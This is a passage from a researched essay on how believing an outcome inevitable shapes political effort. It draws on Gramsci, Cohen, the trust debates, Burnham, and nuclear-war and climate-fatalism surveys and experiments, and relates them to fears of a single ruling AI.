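### Useful in defeat, harmful in power

Antonio Gramsci (1932), an Italian communist leader imprisoned by Mussolini's government, argued in *The Study of Philosophy and of Historical Materialism* that the effect of believing that victory is certain depends on the believer's position. When a movement has lost the initiative and suffers repeated defeats, "mechanical determinism becomes a formidable power of moral resistance". Its members tell themselves that they have lost for now but that the nature of things is on their side. Gramsci compared this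 belief to a religion and to a drug, and thought it concealed a real will to act that the weak were ashamed to admit.

Gramsci thought that belief in certain victory became dangerous once the powerless people who held it had to lead, because someone responsible for running an economy can't rely on events to take care of it. He was harshest about intellectuals who turned this popular belief into a systematic philosophy, which he said produced passivity and foolish self-satisfaction. He proposed giving up fatalist Marxism while honouring its past role. He also denied that the belief had ever been safe for everyone to hold, since some part of even the most powerless group is always leading.

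Gramsci's idea is the most useful in the socialist debate because it helps predict how different people will respond to a belief in inevitability. Believing that the future is fixed does little harm to people with no influence, and may give them the stamina to keep meeting, but it does a lot of harm to people with a law to draft or a budget to spend. If Gramsci was right, the belief that AI must unify would do more harm among legislators than among the general public. But he was interpreting his own movement, and he didn't compare parties that held the doctrine with parties that didn't. The comfort he described also comes from expecting to win, so it isn't available to someone who opposes AI unification but believes it is inevitable.

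### What certainty led socialists to neglect

The philosopher G. A. Cohen, who grew up in a communist family, asked why people who thought socialism inevitable had bothered to struggle for it. He answered in a footnote, quoted in Jacobin's *If You Want to Understand Marxism, Read G. A. Cohen* (2022), that the revolution was inevitable because of what people, being rational, were bound to do, not in spite of what they did. He gave a second answer in his 1996 lecture on equality (Gifford Lectures, *Equality*). He explained that Marxists were certain equality would come, but not when or with how much suffering, so they still had every reason to bring it about sooner and less painfully, as a midwife does with a birth.

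The midwife's work is a kind of shaping, and the model of prevention and shaping set out earlier implies that certainty should lead people towards shaping. Cohen complains that the Marxists did only a small part of this work. Because they believed equality was coming and welcomed it, they thought it a waste of time to ask exactly what it required or why it was right. In Prague in 1964, Cohen asked his uncle, an editor of an international communist journal, about justice and communist practice. "Don't talk to me about morality," his uncle said, adding that he was fighting for his class.

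Marxists had expected the workers to be the majority of society, to produce its wealth, to be exploited, and to be in desperate need, all at the same time. Workers would then have both a reason to change society and the power to do it. In rich countries, however, these traits came to belong to different people, and the neediest were often not workers. Socialists then had to choose between claims based on producing wealth and claims based on needing it, a question they had hardly discussed. In the preface to the Gifford Lectures, Cohen called the belief that history supplies its own solutions "a disastrous mistake" and gave it much of the blame for Marxism's failure in the twentieth century. He thought the goal was no less worth fighting for if it was not inevitable.

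He was a philosopher looking back on his own tradition, and war, dictatorship and economic failure contributed at least as much to that failure. But the narrower point, that people who are certain of a good outcome have little reason to work out what it should look like, holds up well. An enthusiast who thinks that a single AI must come and will be wise likewise has little reason to ask who can dismiss it, who can appeal against its decisions and what it owes to people who produce nothing.

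A 1963 article in the British journal International Socialism pointed out that socialists had begun by telling working people that the existing order was not inevitable and that their choices could change it. Too often they had ended by telling them that its overthrow was inevitable, which left those choices as unimportant as before.

### Predestination and hard work

Gramsci also saw this strength in religion. He thought simple Christians had drawn energy from their belief that heaven was certain, and that Calvinism was a stronger example because its strict doctrine of predestination had accompanied a great expansion of enterprise. The German sociologist Max Weber had explained this in *The Protestant Ethic and the Spirit of Capitalism*, first published in 1904–05. Calvinists believed that God had decided before they were born who would be saved, and that nothing they did could change this.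 Weber conceded in a note that fatalism was the only logical conclusion, but he thought believers worked hard instead because they couldn't bear not knowing whether they were saved. Their pastors told them they had a duty to believe themselves chosen, and recommended steady work in a worldly occupation as the best way to become confident of it, though work could not earn salvation.

The Calvinist mechanism works only if the fixed outcome differs from person to person and effort counts as a sign of being among the lucky. If a single AI would rule everyone alike, effort can't be such a sign. A company convinced that one developer will win everything is closer to the Calvinist position, since its staff can take each success as a sign that they will be the winners.

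In *Beyond Work Ethic* (2013), Christoph Basten and Frank Betz looked for lasting effects of the Reformation by comparing modern referendum results across an old religious border in what is now western Switzerland. In the sixteenth century the rulers of Bern imposed the Reformation on one side, while neighbouring communities under Fribourg stayed Catholic. Basten and Betz estimated that Reformed Protestantism, the branch that includes Calvinism, lowered the vote for more leisure by 14 percentage points and the vote for redistribution of income by 5. Bern chose the religion for these villagers, so the result can't be due merely to hard-working people choosing a faith that valued work.

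It still doesn't isolate predestination, because the Reformed church also brought Bible reading, moral discipline and a different relation to the state, and few voters four centuries later can have been anxious about whether God had chosen them for salvation. Other evidence gives Weber less support. Davide Cantoni's *The Economic Effects of the Protestant Reformation* (2015) followed 272 cities in the German lands from 1300 to 1900 and found that Protestant ones grew no faster than Catholic ones, although most Protestants there were Lutherans, for whom predestination mattered less. Weber's account remains a good explanation of how a fatalist doctrine could make people work, but whether the doctrine did so on a scale that changed economies is much less certain.

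### Trusts and Roosevelt's economic law

In the years before the First World War, Americans also argued about whether industrial unification was inevitable. The argument was over trusts, as people called combinations that brought most of an industry under one control, such as Standard Oil in oil refining and U.S. Steel. The Sherman Act of 1890 had outlawed combinations in restraint of trade, but the country's greatest wave of mergers followed it. Politicians had to decide whether to enforce the law more strictly or give up on the idea behind it.

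In a speech at Osawatomie, Kansas, in August 1910, former president Theodore Roosevelt said that combinations in industry resulted from "an imperative economic law which cannot be repealed by political legislation". He argued that the attempt to prohibit them had largely failed, and that the government should instead control them completely in the public interest. In 1912 he ran for president again for the new Progressive Party, whose platform called for a strong federal commission to supervise large corporations permanently, much as another commission already supervised the railways.

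Roosevelt had redirected his effort rather than withdrawn it, since he had founded a party. But he had held a version of the belief in his speech for a decade while prosecuting trusts. In his first annual message to Congress, in 1901, he said that the government should supervise combinations instead of prohibiting them, and a few months later he sued to break up Northern Securities, a giant railway holding company. The redirection also suited some of his backers. George Perkins, who helped to fund and run the new party, had been a partner of the banker J. P. Morgan and sat on the board of U.S. Steel.

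His opponent Woodrow Wilson took advice from Louis Brandeis, a Boston lawyer who denied that any such economic law existed. Brandeis argued that the great trusts owed their existence to promoters seeking to escape competition and collect fees, rather than to superior efficiency, and that they had survived through unfair practices that a law could forbid. He also thought businesses became less efficient past a certain size. In his campaign speeches, collected in *The New Freedom* (1913), Wilson said that large-scale business might well be unavoidable in a modern economy, but that this didn't mean the combinations then dominating American industry had arisen naturally or that the public had to accept them. He defined a trust as an arrangement to get rid of competition, and a big business as one that had survived it.

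Wilson's other objection applies most directly to anyone who proposes to accept a single winner and regulate it. He did not expect monopolists to restrain themselves, and said that if there were men big enough to own the government of the United States, they would own it. Regulation works only if the regulator is stronger than what it regulates, and tolerating concentration may weaken the government that has to do the regulating. Roosevelt could reply that a government too weak to supervise the trusts was also too weak to break them up.

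The American Socialists agreed with Roosevelt that business combination was unavoidable, but he wanted to supervise the trusts and their candidate, Eugene Debs, wanted the public to own them. The socialist theorist Karl Kautsky had written that the centralisation of business prepared the road for the social organisation of production. Debs got about 6 per cent of the vote in 1912, against 27 for Roosevelt and 42 for Wilson.

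Congress settled the matter in 1914 with two laws that mixed the programmes:

| | What it did | Whose idea it resembled |
|---|---|---|
| Clayton Act | Restricted particular practices where they would substantially lessen competition, among them price discrimination, exclusive contracts and buying a competitor's shares | Brandeis and Wilson: competition can be restored by forbidding the methods that destroy it |
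| Federal Trade Commission Act | Set up a permanent expert commission that could investigate companies and order them to stop unfair methods of competition | Roosevelt: only a standing agency can keep up with large corporations |

Wilson had wanted a precise list of offences and a fairly weak commission. Brandeis came round to a stronger one in 1914, and Wilson followed him. The commission took the form Roosevelt favoured, but it served Brandeis's aim of protecting competition rather than licensing monopolies. The compromise left gaps, including one in the Clayton Act, which covered purchases of a competitor's shares but not of its factories until Congress changed the law in 1950.

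Roosevelt's economic law did not hold up very well. U.S. Steel, the most famous combination, lost market share for decades after its founding, though large firms continued to dominate many industries. If Congress had assumed that monopolies were permanent and written only rules for supervising them, it would have given up tools that turned out to have some use. The belief also affected political effort in more complicated ways than the slogan "control instead of prevention" suggests. It changed what Roosevelt campaigned for and led Wilson and Brandeis to argue that he was wrong, and the dispute ended in a law that neither side had proposed.

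### Burnham's bid for world empire

James Burnham had been a leading American follower of Trotsky before he gave up Marxism in 1940. He kept the habit of large forecasts. *The Struggle for the World* (1947) argued, in outline, as follows:

1. Civilisation can't survive for long if rival powers hold atomic weapons.
2. Only a monopoly of the weapons removes the danger.
3. Governments will not agree to a world authority in time.
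4. So the monopoly will belong to a world empire, if it belongs to anybody.
5. Only the United States and the Soviet Union are in a position to build one, and the Soviet Union is already trying.
6. The United States must therefore try too.

Burnham wanted a political union with Britain and its dominions as a first step, an offensive against communism abroad, and the suppression of the Communist Party at home. He thought the contest was certain, but he didn't claim that the Americans were certain to win it. This is a pure form of the race response, which holds that someone must win but that who wins is still undecided.

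All the later steps depend on the third, and Burnham was right that no world authority would come soon. But the argument also works only if the first step is strictly true, and when the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, neither an empire nor an atomic war followed. The rivalry lasted four decades. Rival states still hold atomic weapons and the danger Burnham feared remains, but his argument did not allow for several nuclear powers frightening one another yet avoiding atomic war, as they have.

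In *Second Thoughts on James Burnham* (1946), George Orwell argued that Burnham predicted victory for whichever side was winning. Burnham expected Germany to win while it was ahead, and by the winter of 1944–45, with the Red Army advancing, he was describing Stalin as a great man on his way to dominating Eurasia. Orwell blamed the worship of power. "Whoever is winning at the moment will always seem to be invincible," he wrote. On this view, people admire a power first and then come to believe its victory is inevitable, so a person who then joins the stronger side is acting on a preference he already had.

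In his 1947 review of Burnham's new book, Orwell took its warning seriously but thought Burnham too ready to believe that muddled historical processes would happen suddenly and logically. That year, in *Toward European Unity*, he proposed a democratic socialist federation of western Europe as an alternative to the United States and the Soviet Union, and admitted that its chances were poor. He compared a socialist to a doctor with an almost hopeless case, whose duty as a doctor is to assume that the patient may recover, even though as a scientist he must admit that the patient will probably die. The idle argument also uses a doctor and a patient, but Orwell reached the opposite conclusion. His comparison depends on the case being only *almost* hopeless. If the patient were certain to die whatever anyone did, the doctor's duty to treat him would be much harder to explain.

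### World government by consent

Many people who rejected Burnham's conclusion accepted his first two premises. Emery Reves's *The Anatomy of Peace* (1945), a bestseller that Albert Einstein recommended, argued that sovereign states would keep fighting until they came under a common law, and that conquest would unite them if consent did not. American campaigners merged several groups into the United World Federalists in 1947. By 1949 the organisation had nearly 50,000 members, and more than a hundred members of the House of Representatives had sponsored a resolution calling for the United Nations to develop into a world federation.

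Reves and Burnham both thought that independent states with atomic bombs could not last. Reves concluded that people should write a world constitution, and Burnham concluded that the United States should win. They disagreed about whether governments could unite by agreement, a question that no forecast of the end state could settle.

The world federalists' slogan, "one world or none", presented a choice. They expected catastrophe unless people acted, and they said that the necessary action was possible. This is a weaker belief than inevitability, but it gives people a much better reason to campaign. Its appeal faded after the Korean War began in 1950. Few Americans could then picture a federation with the Soviet Union, opponents called the federalists disloyal, and several state legislatures withdrew resolutions they had passed in support. The United World Federalists shrank quickly. As far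 as anyone can tell, its members still believed that world law was necessary. However, it had become much harder to believe that working for it would bring it about, and believing that a goal is inevitable does not give people that confidence in their own efforts.

### A manifesto from evolution

The Australian writer John Stewart brought the evolutionary argument into politics with *The Evolutionary Manifesto* (2008). He reads the history of life as a long rise in the scale of cooperation, and takes a unified and sustainable global society to be the next step. He argues that this process has been blind so far and will advance from here only if enough people understand where it has been heading and decide to carry it forward. He calls on readers to become activists for it.

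This is about as close as the older literature comes to the argument for AI unification from major evolutionary transitions. The author calls for volunteers because he denies that the trend towards larger cooperative units will continue unaided, which puts him closer to the federalists than to Kautsky. His argument also has a gap that Cohen would have recognised. Even if the trend is real, someone still has to explain why this particular union would be good for the people inside it. A reader persuaded only of the trend might as easily resist it, as people have resisted many empires that claimed to be the next stage of history.

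### Why the cases can't settle what causes what

Plekhanov quoted the philosopher Fichte, "As the man is, so is his philosophy." He was mocking people who complained about necessity and did nothing, and he insisted that their upbringing, not the doctrine, had made them idle. The same reasoning undermines his own examples. If temperament explains why one believer in necessity does nothing, it can also explain why Cromwell acted, and Cromwell might have won as many battles if he had believed in free will. Active people may choose doctrines that encourage action, or interpret whatever doctrine they hold as a reason to act.

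The surviving record also overrepresents believers who stayed active. Plekhanov, Kautsky, Roosevelt, Burnham and Stewart all wrote to recruit people, and they are remembered because of what they did. A printer in Leipzig who decided in 1895 that socialism would arrive without him, and stopped taking part, would have left no pamphlet. The famous believers in inevitability will therefore be energetic people, even if the belief discouraged most of those who adopted it.

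These cases show that believing an outcome is inevitable does not always demobilize people. Believers who welcomed the outcome tended to prepare for it, those with a government to run turned to regulation, and those who saw an open contest for the top place wanted to compete for it. The evidence doesn't show how many people responded each way, or how many would have done the same without the belief. The Social Democrats' dues books, for example, recorded who had paid but not whether they thought socialism was coming anyway.

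## Surveys on nuclear war and climate change

Pollsters asked people for decades whether they expected nuclear war and what they had done about it, and more recently they have asked the same about climate change. Almost everybody dreads both outcomes, so these surveys are a fair guide to people who fear a single ruling AI but a poor one to people who hope to own it.

### Expecting a nuclear war and doing nothing

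The psychologist Susan Fiske (1986), in *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War*, reviewed more than 50 studies of Americans' responses to nuclear weapons since 1945. On average, people in a Pittsburgh survey put the chance of a nuclear war in their lifetimes at one in three, and a Chicago sample put it at one in two. About 70 per cent of Americans rated their own chances of surviving one as poor, up from about 40 per cent in the 1950s. By their own estimates, people had roughly a one in three chance of dying in a nuclear attack. Some 77 per cent supported a mutual freeze, under which the United States and the Soviet Union would both stop adding to their nuclear arsenals.

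Most of them did not write to their representatives, join or fund an antinuclear group, or sign a petition. Age, gender and social class did not reliably predict who did any of these things.

Fiske attributed much of this apparent fatalism to people's general political inactivity. Most people rarely do anything political beyond voting, on any issue, and many don't vote. She also found no evidence that people expected their actions to have consequences. She compared the average citizen to a friend with cancer who had about a one-in-three chance of dying of it, believed she could do nothing to change the odds, and got on with her life. Fiske argued that if people are right that their activism would achieve nothing, their inaction is not irrational, however terrible the war would be. Nobody knew whether they were right, and informed people disagreed.

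In *People's Reactions to Nuclear War*, Fiske (1987) warned psychologists active on the issue not to assume that everyone else shared their alarm. Her warning applies equally to people who spend their days thinking about concentrated AI power and wonder why others don't.

A few people in these studies were fatalists in a stricter sense. Hamilton and colleagues at Colorado State University, whose unpublished work Fiske describes, sorted people by their outlook on the nuclear threat. "Altruistic fatalists" thought that war was quite possible and that nobody could prevent it, and concluded that in the meantime they should work for the good of humanity. They reported little anxiety. "Hedonists" thought war was likely and concluded that they should enjoy themselves while they could. "Disarmists" thought and worried about war the most. The evidence is preliminary, but the altruistic fatalists are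 an example of people who believed a catastrophe was unpreventable and still made an effort, though for other causes.

### Activists and survivalists

Activists against nuclear weapons were a tiny minority, and their opinions on policy were only somewhat stronger than everyone else's. Fiske found that they also thought about nuclear war more often, on the order of several minutes a day, and had a stronger sense of efficacy, the belief that individual or group action can change the result.

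The clearest comparison comes from a 1983 study by Tom Tyler and Kathleen McGraw. They compared antinuclear activists with the general public and with survivalists, who prepared to live through a war by building shelters, storing food and water, and planning family evacuations. The table combines their results with those of the other surveys Fiske reviewed.

| | Antinuclear activists | Survivalists | Most people |
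|---|---|---|---|
| How likely is war? | More likely than most people thought | Relatively likely | Between one chance in three and one in two |
| Can citizens prevent it? | Yes, by working together | No | No |
| Could I survive it? | No | Yes | Probably not |
| What did they do? | Wrote to Congress, gave money, joined groups | Prepared their own households | Little beyond telling pollsters they supported a freeze |

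Activists and survivalists both took the danger of nuclear war seriously, so their estimates of the risk can't explain why activists lobbied and survivalists prepared to survive a war. They differed over what could be done. Activists thought that governments had created the danger and that citizens could and should remove it. Survivalists held historical forces responsible, rather than citizens or the government. They reported little worry and, despite their preparations, scored low on belief in their control over their own lives. Studies disagreed about how likely each group thought war was. Fiske cites one that found no higher estimate among activists and another that casts doubt on the survivalists' pessimism.

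Survivalists come close to believing that war is inevitable, and they were among the most active people in the surveys, but their effort was private. Withdrawal, redirection, racing and resistance don't quite cover this kind of response to AI unification. A household convinced that one company will end up running everything might buy its shares, or train for whatever work it expects the company to leave to people. A campaign for antitrust law would lose these people as completely as if they had given up, although they would not feel that they had.

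The comparison can't establish that efficacy produced the activism. People who have helped organise a successful march have reason to believe that marches work. Activists also took part in other kinds of politics, felt more in control of life in general, and had friends and relatives who approved of their activism. Any of these could account for both their sense of efficacy and their activism.

### Why a bigger danger may not produce more effort

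Efficacy is easy to confuse with optimism about the outcome. An optimist thinks the catastrophe is unlikely. Someone with a sense of efficacy may think it very likely, as Tyler and McGraw's activists did, and also think that people can make it less so. Several beliefs have to hold together before a person acts on a shared danger:

1. The danger is real and serious.
2. Some course of action would reduce it.
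3. Enough other people will take part for that action to work.
4. I am able to do my share, and my share is worth the trouble.

The first belief is perceived risk, and the other three make up efficacy. Health psychologists make a similar distinction. Kenneth Beck and Arthur Frankel, for instance, concluded that people protect themselves when they recognise a danger, believe that the recommended plan will reduce it, and feel confident that they can carry it out. The third belief matters for public dangers because, unlike quitting smoking, reducing them takes many people.

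Someone who believes the outcome is inevitable rejects the second belief, which makes the third and fourth irrelevant. Fiske's average citizen may have accepted the first two and doubted only the others. Both look the same in a survey that counts who signed a petition, but persuading them to act would take different arguments.

In *Why Doesn't Everyone Work to Prevent Nuclear War*, Kenneth Fuld and J. A. Nevin (1988) used decision theory to explain inaction, which they traced to a sense that individual action doesn't matter. A high estimate of the risk can't make up for this because, as in the model of prevention and shaping, the gain from working against an outcome depends on how far the work can lower its probability. Someone who thinks war is 90 per cent likely and unstoppable has less reason to work against it than someone who thinks it is 50 per cent likely and preventable.

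Fuld and Nevin also argued that people who see no difference between the results of acting and not acting may stop telling real threats from false ones. Someone who can leave a building when the fire alarm sounds has good reason to learn to recognize a false alarm, while someone locked inside does not. If this is right, the two traits of Fiske's activists are connected, because people who feel powerless also have less reason to keep thinking about the danger. The argument rests on reasoning rather than measurement. It implies that teaching people about the threat is unlikely to work unless they also come to believe they can do something about it, a conclusion many campaigners at the time resisted.

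Campaigners can take that advice too literally and tell people that one ordinary person's letter will prevent a war. This is usually false, and a listener who notices will trust the speaker less. Campaigners can avoid the problem by saying how many people are needed.

### A terrifying film

In November 1983 American television broadcast *The Day After*, a drama about a nuclear attack and the misery that follows. Dozens of researchers measured its effects, and Fiske cites more than a dozen reports that found no change in viewers' opinions on nuclear policy. Some researchers sampled a single classroom and others the whole country, and they questioned people minutes to months after the broadcast.

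The film did make people gloomier about medical care, food supplies, shelters and their own chances of surviving a war. One pair of researchers found more hopelessness and less desire to survive both among people who had watched it and among people who hadn't, so the publicity probably mattered more than the film. People thought about nuclear war more often for a few weeks. Some called a free number given out by antinuclear groups, mostly to ask for information, but the White House, Congress and the networks did not receive large numbers of letters or calls.

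The film made viewers picture nuclear war as more horrible, but it did not make them think war was more likely or feel less able to influence governments. Because their sense of efficacy did not change, there was little reason to expect their political effort to change. The lack of change in political effort is therefore weak evidence about inevitability beliefs. It suggests that making a catastrophe seem more horrible, without changing people's view of whether they can prevent it, neither mobilizes nor demobilizes many of them.

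A University of Connecticut dissertation, *Psychological responses to the threat of nuclear war*, included one of these studies, a quasi-experiment that compared people who had chosen to watch the film with people who had not. Watching it had no effect. People who felt more control over political events were more likely to choose to watch, so a documentary may not reach people who feel resigned.

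The dissertation's second study was a true experiment in which people received a message designed to raise their sense of efficacy, frighten them, or inform them. Fear increased activism among women and decreased it among men. This difference comes from a single experiment and may be a fluke, but it shows how an average effect near zero could hide increases in some people and decreases in others. In the third study, a statistical model of the same data, people's intentions to act depended directly on how far they denied the threat and how much power they felt they had over political events.

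### Apathy from reassurance

Surveys taken at one moment can't explain why antinuclear activism rose and fell while the weapons stayed. The historian Paul Boyer (1984), in *From Activism to Apathy*, studied the longest lull in that activism. The share of Americans who named war, especially nuclear war, as the country's most urgent problem fell from 64 per cent in 1959 to 16 per cent in 1965. When Gallup asked in 1969 for the two or three most important problems, 2 per cent mentioned the danger of nuclear war. The 1969 question had a different form, but allowing several answers should have made a mention more likely.

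Organisations also shrank or shifted their focus. The Student Peace Union had drawn hundreds of delegates to its conventions, but only 25 came in the spring of 1964, and it disbanded. SANE, the main group campaigning against nuclear tests, had filled much of Madison Square Garden in 1960. In July 1966 disarmament was ninth on its board's agenda, and every other item was about Vietnam. SANE dropped "nuclear" from its name in 1969.

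The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton had a theory that made this a kind of despair. From his interviews with survivors of Hiroshima he developed the idea of "psychic numbing", in which people deaden their feelings about a threat too terrible to face. Boyer took the idea seriously but thought it could not explain the timing. The prospect of annihilation was there in 1960, when thousands marched, and in 1970, when hardly anyone did. He offered five causes specific to the period:

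- The test ban treaty of 1963 and later agreements gave an impression of progress, although the United States carried out more nuclear tests in the five years after the treaty than in the five years before.
- Tests moved underground, memories of Hiroshima faded, and the weapons became hard to imagine.
- Government officials promoted nuclear power as a source of cheap energy, medicine and peace, and the hopeful picture crowded out the frightening one.
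- The doctrine of deterrence, that each side's ability to retaliate would stop the other from attacking, made large arsenals seem safe.
- The Vietnam War took over the attention of activists, and the student radicals of the New Left had other priorities.

Nearly all of this is reassurance or distraction. Even the radical Students for a Democratic Society, who opposed the government on most things, assumed in 1963 that the government's managers were rational enough to avoid a nuclear war. Only one part of Boyer's account resembles fatalism. A small group of experts working with secret data had come to control nuclear strategy, and the political scientist Hans Morgenthau wrote that Congress and the public had little more than the illusion of making decisions. A citizen who believed him would have felt powerless to influence policy, however large or small she thought the risk was.

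Boyer relied on polls, minutes, magazine articles and the complaints of disappointed campaigners. He had no surveys that asked inactive people whether they felt safe or powerless, and people who had despaired might have told a pollster that Vietnam was the bigger problem. But the earlier period supports his argument. In 1959 officials in Washington worried about *On the Beach*, a film in which the last people alive, in Australia, choose suicide over death from radiation. Leo Hoegh, the director of civil defence, told the cabinet that it produced "a feeling of utter hopelessness" and would undermine efforts to get people to prepare. Analysts at the State Department and the United States Information Agency feared instead that its appeal might lead audiences towards "radical solutions" for banning the weapons. The campaign against testing peaked in the years around the film's release, though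 it was already under way and its peak can't be credited to the film.

### The freeze movement and the choice of remedy

The lull ended around 1980. Relations with the Soviet Union had broken down, officials in the Reagan administration talked about fighting a nuclear war, and public fear returned. This time there was also a simple demand, a mutual freeze on nuclear weapons. In June 1982 a crowd that many estimates put near a million gathered in New York to support disarmament. Later that year voters approved a freeze in most of the states that held a referendum on it, and in 1983 the House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution. The people who supported these efforts were more pessimistic about surviving a nuclear war than Americans had been in the 1950s, so it is hard to argue that pessimism had paralysed the country.

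Frightening talks helped to build the antinuclear movement. Helen Caldicott, an Australian doctor who revived the group Physicians for Social Responsibility, became famous for describing in detail what a nuclear warhead would do to the town she was speaking in. By 1984 the group's executive director, Jane Wales, thought the time for such talks had passed. She said someone in the audience had interrupted the speech one evening to ask, "We know all that, but what can we do?" The speech had been written for complacent people, but it was now reaching people who were already frightened and had no remedy. When the nuclear freeze campaign failed to change government policy, some supporters turned to other approaches and others left the movement.

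Apathy from reassurance and apathy from fatalism therefore need different responses, and the response to one can worsen the other. People who feel safe need evidence that the danger is real, and hearing only that disarmament is going well gives them another reason to relax. People who feel helpless need to see something that works. Another lecture on blast and fallout may confirm their view that there is no way out. People absorbed in another cause may need neither response. SANE's members in 1966, for example, were not apathetic.

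Asking people how likely an outcome is and whether anyone could prevent it would usually distinguish fatalists from others who take no action, and the same is true for AI. People who have done nothing to oppose concentrated AI power may think that a single ruling AI is science fiction, expect it to be kind, believe that nothing can stop it, or be caring for a sick parent. Only those who believe that nothing can stop it are fatalists, and a poll that records only inactivity can't identify them.

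### How many people think it is too late for the climate

Climate surveys come closer to asking directly about inevitability, because many include some version of the statement that it is already too late to act. Ipsos' *Earth Day 2026* (2026) found that, across 31 countries, 48 per cent of people said it was not too late to tackle climate change, 25 per cent believed it was already beyond control, and 27 per cent took neither position. *People and Climate Change 2026* (2026), which reports on the same Ipsos polling, found that 52 per cent disagreed that there was no point in changing their own behaviour.

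National figures vary widely. In India, Ipsos (2026) found 62 per cent saying that it may be too late, and linked their pessimism to their experience of floods, landslides and polluted air. In Canada, the environmentalist David Suzuki declared the fight against climate change lost in July 2025. Weeks later Ross, in *Are Canadians Climate Doomers?*, surveyed 1,431 Canadians and classed only 11 to 12 per cent as climate doomers. Ross used a demanding definition, in which climate change is an unstoppable catastrophe and it is too late for effective action. Some of the gap between the two countries must be real, but some probably comes from the difference between saying that it "is" too late and that it "may be" too late.

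The direction of a survey question affects how its answers can be interpreted. In the United States, 60 per cent of the adults surveyed for the Yale Program on Climate Change Communication's *Climate Change in the American Mind* (2025) disagreed that it was already too late to do anything about global warming, and 55 per cent disagreed that one person's actions make no difference. But 15 per cent of the sample thought that global warming was not happening. People who see no problem can also disagree that it is too late to act, so the 60 per cent includes some people who are hopeful about climate action and some who think none is needed.

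The argument that it's too late seems to be more common than the belief. *Too late to save the planet?*, Broom's article for the World Economic Forum, reports research in which "it's too late" had become the dominant myth among climate sceptics over a decade. John Cook, one of the researchers, thought that opponents of climate policy had changed tactics because denying the science no longer worked. Ross's summary says the central finding in Canada was a large perception gap. If people do overestimate how many others have given up, that mistake alone could do harm. In the earlier example, where stopping unification took 40 people out of 100, the effort failed simply because people wrongly thought few would join.

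Survey trends look more like Boyer's account than like mass despair. Between 2022 and 2025, worry about the effects of climate change rose in 18 of the 27 countries that Ipsos' *People and Climate Change 2025* (2025) could compare. But people felt less obliged to act. Over a slightly longer period, the share who said that individuals who don't act are failing future generations fell in every country with earlier figures, and stood at 64 per cent across all 32 countries in 2025. In 2026 climate change ranked only 11th among the world's worries, behind crime, unemployment and inflation, according to Ipsos' *People and Climate Change*. The Vietnam War similarly displaced nuclear war among people's worries.

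### Whether climate fatalists do less

*Unstoppable climate change?* by Adam Mayer and E. Keith Smith (2019) is the largest study of what people do when they believe climate change can't be stopped. It combined two international surveys covering more than 50,000 people in 48 countries. One was a Eurobarometer, the European Union's regular opinion poll, and the other included poorer countries in transition. Mayer and Smith looked at whether people said they had changed their behaviour because of climate change, and whether they said they would pay something to address it.

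People who saw climate change as dangerous were more likely to report both, while people who thought it unstoppable were less likely to. The link between seeing a danger and responding to it was also different for people who thought climate change unstoppable. Mayer and Smith's explanation is that fatalism can thwart action even among people who are concerned. The nuclear surveys would lead one to expect this result, which comes from a far larger sample and a question closer to inevitability.

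Mayer and Smith define climate fatalism as the belief that climate change is unstoppable together with a related lack of agency to affect it, so their result can't distinguish belief in inevitability from low efficacy. With 50,000 respondents, even a small difference will be statistically detectable, so statistical significance doesn't show that the difference is large. They used one general measure of behaviour instead of asking about particular acts, which is sensible because a family in a middle-income country may not be able to buy solar panels at any price. But people often overstate what they have done about climate change, and respondents who say they would pay don't actually have to.

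A deeper problem is that people may use fatalism to excuse inaction, as a tired campaigner might. Someone who doesn't want to give up his car has a motive to conclude that doing so would make no difference. The data would look the same for Cook's sceptics, who took up "too late" after other arguments had failed, and for someone whose poverty, exhaustion and experience of being ignored by officials produced both the belief and the inaction. Surveying the same people twice would help show whether those who became fatalists between interviews then did less. Experiments that randomly assign people to read different messages address the problem more directly, but they usually cover only a few minutes of a person's life.

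A British study published in 2026 avoided one of these difficulties by measuring effort instead of asking about it. Its 418 participants, recruited online, rated how strongly they felt ten emotions at that moment, from 0 to 100, and also rated nine climate policies. They could then volunteer for a deliberately tedious task, picking out certain two-digit numbers from pages of sixty. The researchers would have a tree planted for each page a participant finished, up to eight.

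With other emotions held constant, people who felt more fear supported climate policies more, while people who felt more dread supported them less. The researchers suggest that dread is a more intense fear, which makes people defend themselves against the message instead of the danger. The effects were small. On a scale of policy support that ran to 900, someone 20 points higher on fear scored about 22 points higher, and someone 20 points higher on dread scored about 28 points lower. All ten emotions and gender together explained about 5 per cent of the differences in people's support.

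The split may also be a statistical artifact. When two measures overlap as much as fear and dread do, a model that contains both estimates the effect of fear among people with equal dread, and such estimates can easily take opposite signs. The researchers also tested ten emotions against three outcomes, and of those thirty tests, one or two would look significant by chance. Finally, they asked participants how they felt in general, after the climate questions, so the dread participants reported may have been about something other than climate change.

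As a group, the emotions did not predict how many pages people completed, so people who felt fear or dread did not earn noticeably more trees than others. Helplessness, the listed emotion closest to fatalism, was unrelated to both support for the policies and the number of pages completed.

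## Experiments with messages about unstoppable climate change

Surveys can't show whether fatalism causes inaction or excuses it, so experimenters choose at random who reads a gloomy message. Most have in mind a claim by the American climate scientist Michael Mann, who argued in *The New Climate War* (2021) that "doomism", the idea that nobody can now avert catastrophic warming, leads to the same inaction as denial. Doomists, who think there is no solution, see no more reason to cut emissions than deniers, who think there is no problem.

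Mann's argument requires both that doom messages convince people nothing can be done and that this belief leads them to do less. Even if an experiment finds that readers of a gloomy text make less effort, it may not show that they lost hope.

### A tournament in 63 countries

The largest test, *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024), randomly assigned 59,440 people in 63 countries to one of twelve groups. Eleven groups each received a different message that behavioural scientists had proposed to encourage climate action. The control group read an unrelated passage from Charles Dickens's *Great Expectations*.

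One group rated how hopeful, anxious, helpless or guilty they felt about climate change before and after reading a doom message with pictures. They read that the climate was changing much faster than scientists had expected, and that anyone worried mainly about polar bears and rising seas was "barely scratching the surface of what terrors are possible". The table compares this group with the readers of Dickens.

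| Outcome | What participants did | Effect of the doom message |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | Rated the accuracy of four statements, such as "Climate change is a global emergency", from 0 to 100 | No detectable change |
| Policy support | Rated nine policies, such as carbon taxes and more public transport, from 0 to 100 | No detectable change on average, but a fall among people whose belief in climate change was low to moderate |
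| Sharing | Said whether they would post a fact about food and emissions on social media | 12.1 per cent more willing (94 per cent credible range: 9.8 to 14.6) |
| Tree planting | Searched up to eight pages of numbers for particular digits, with a real tree planted for each page | Fewer pages completed |

The effect on sharing was by far the largest that any message had on any outcome. The most effective message for belief raised it by 2.3 per cent, and the most effective for policy support raised that by 2.6 per cent. The fall in tree planting was small, since the researchers describe all eleven messages' effects on that task as ranging from near zero to negative.

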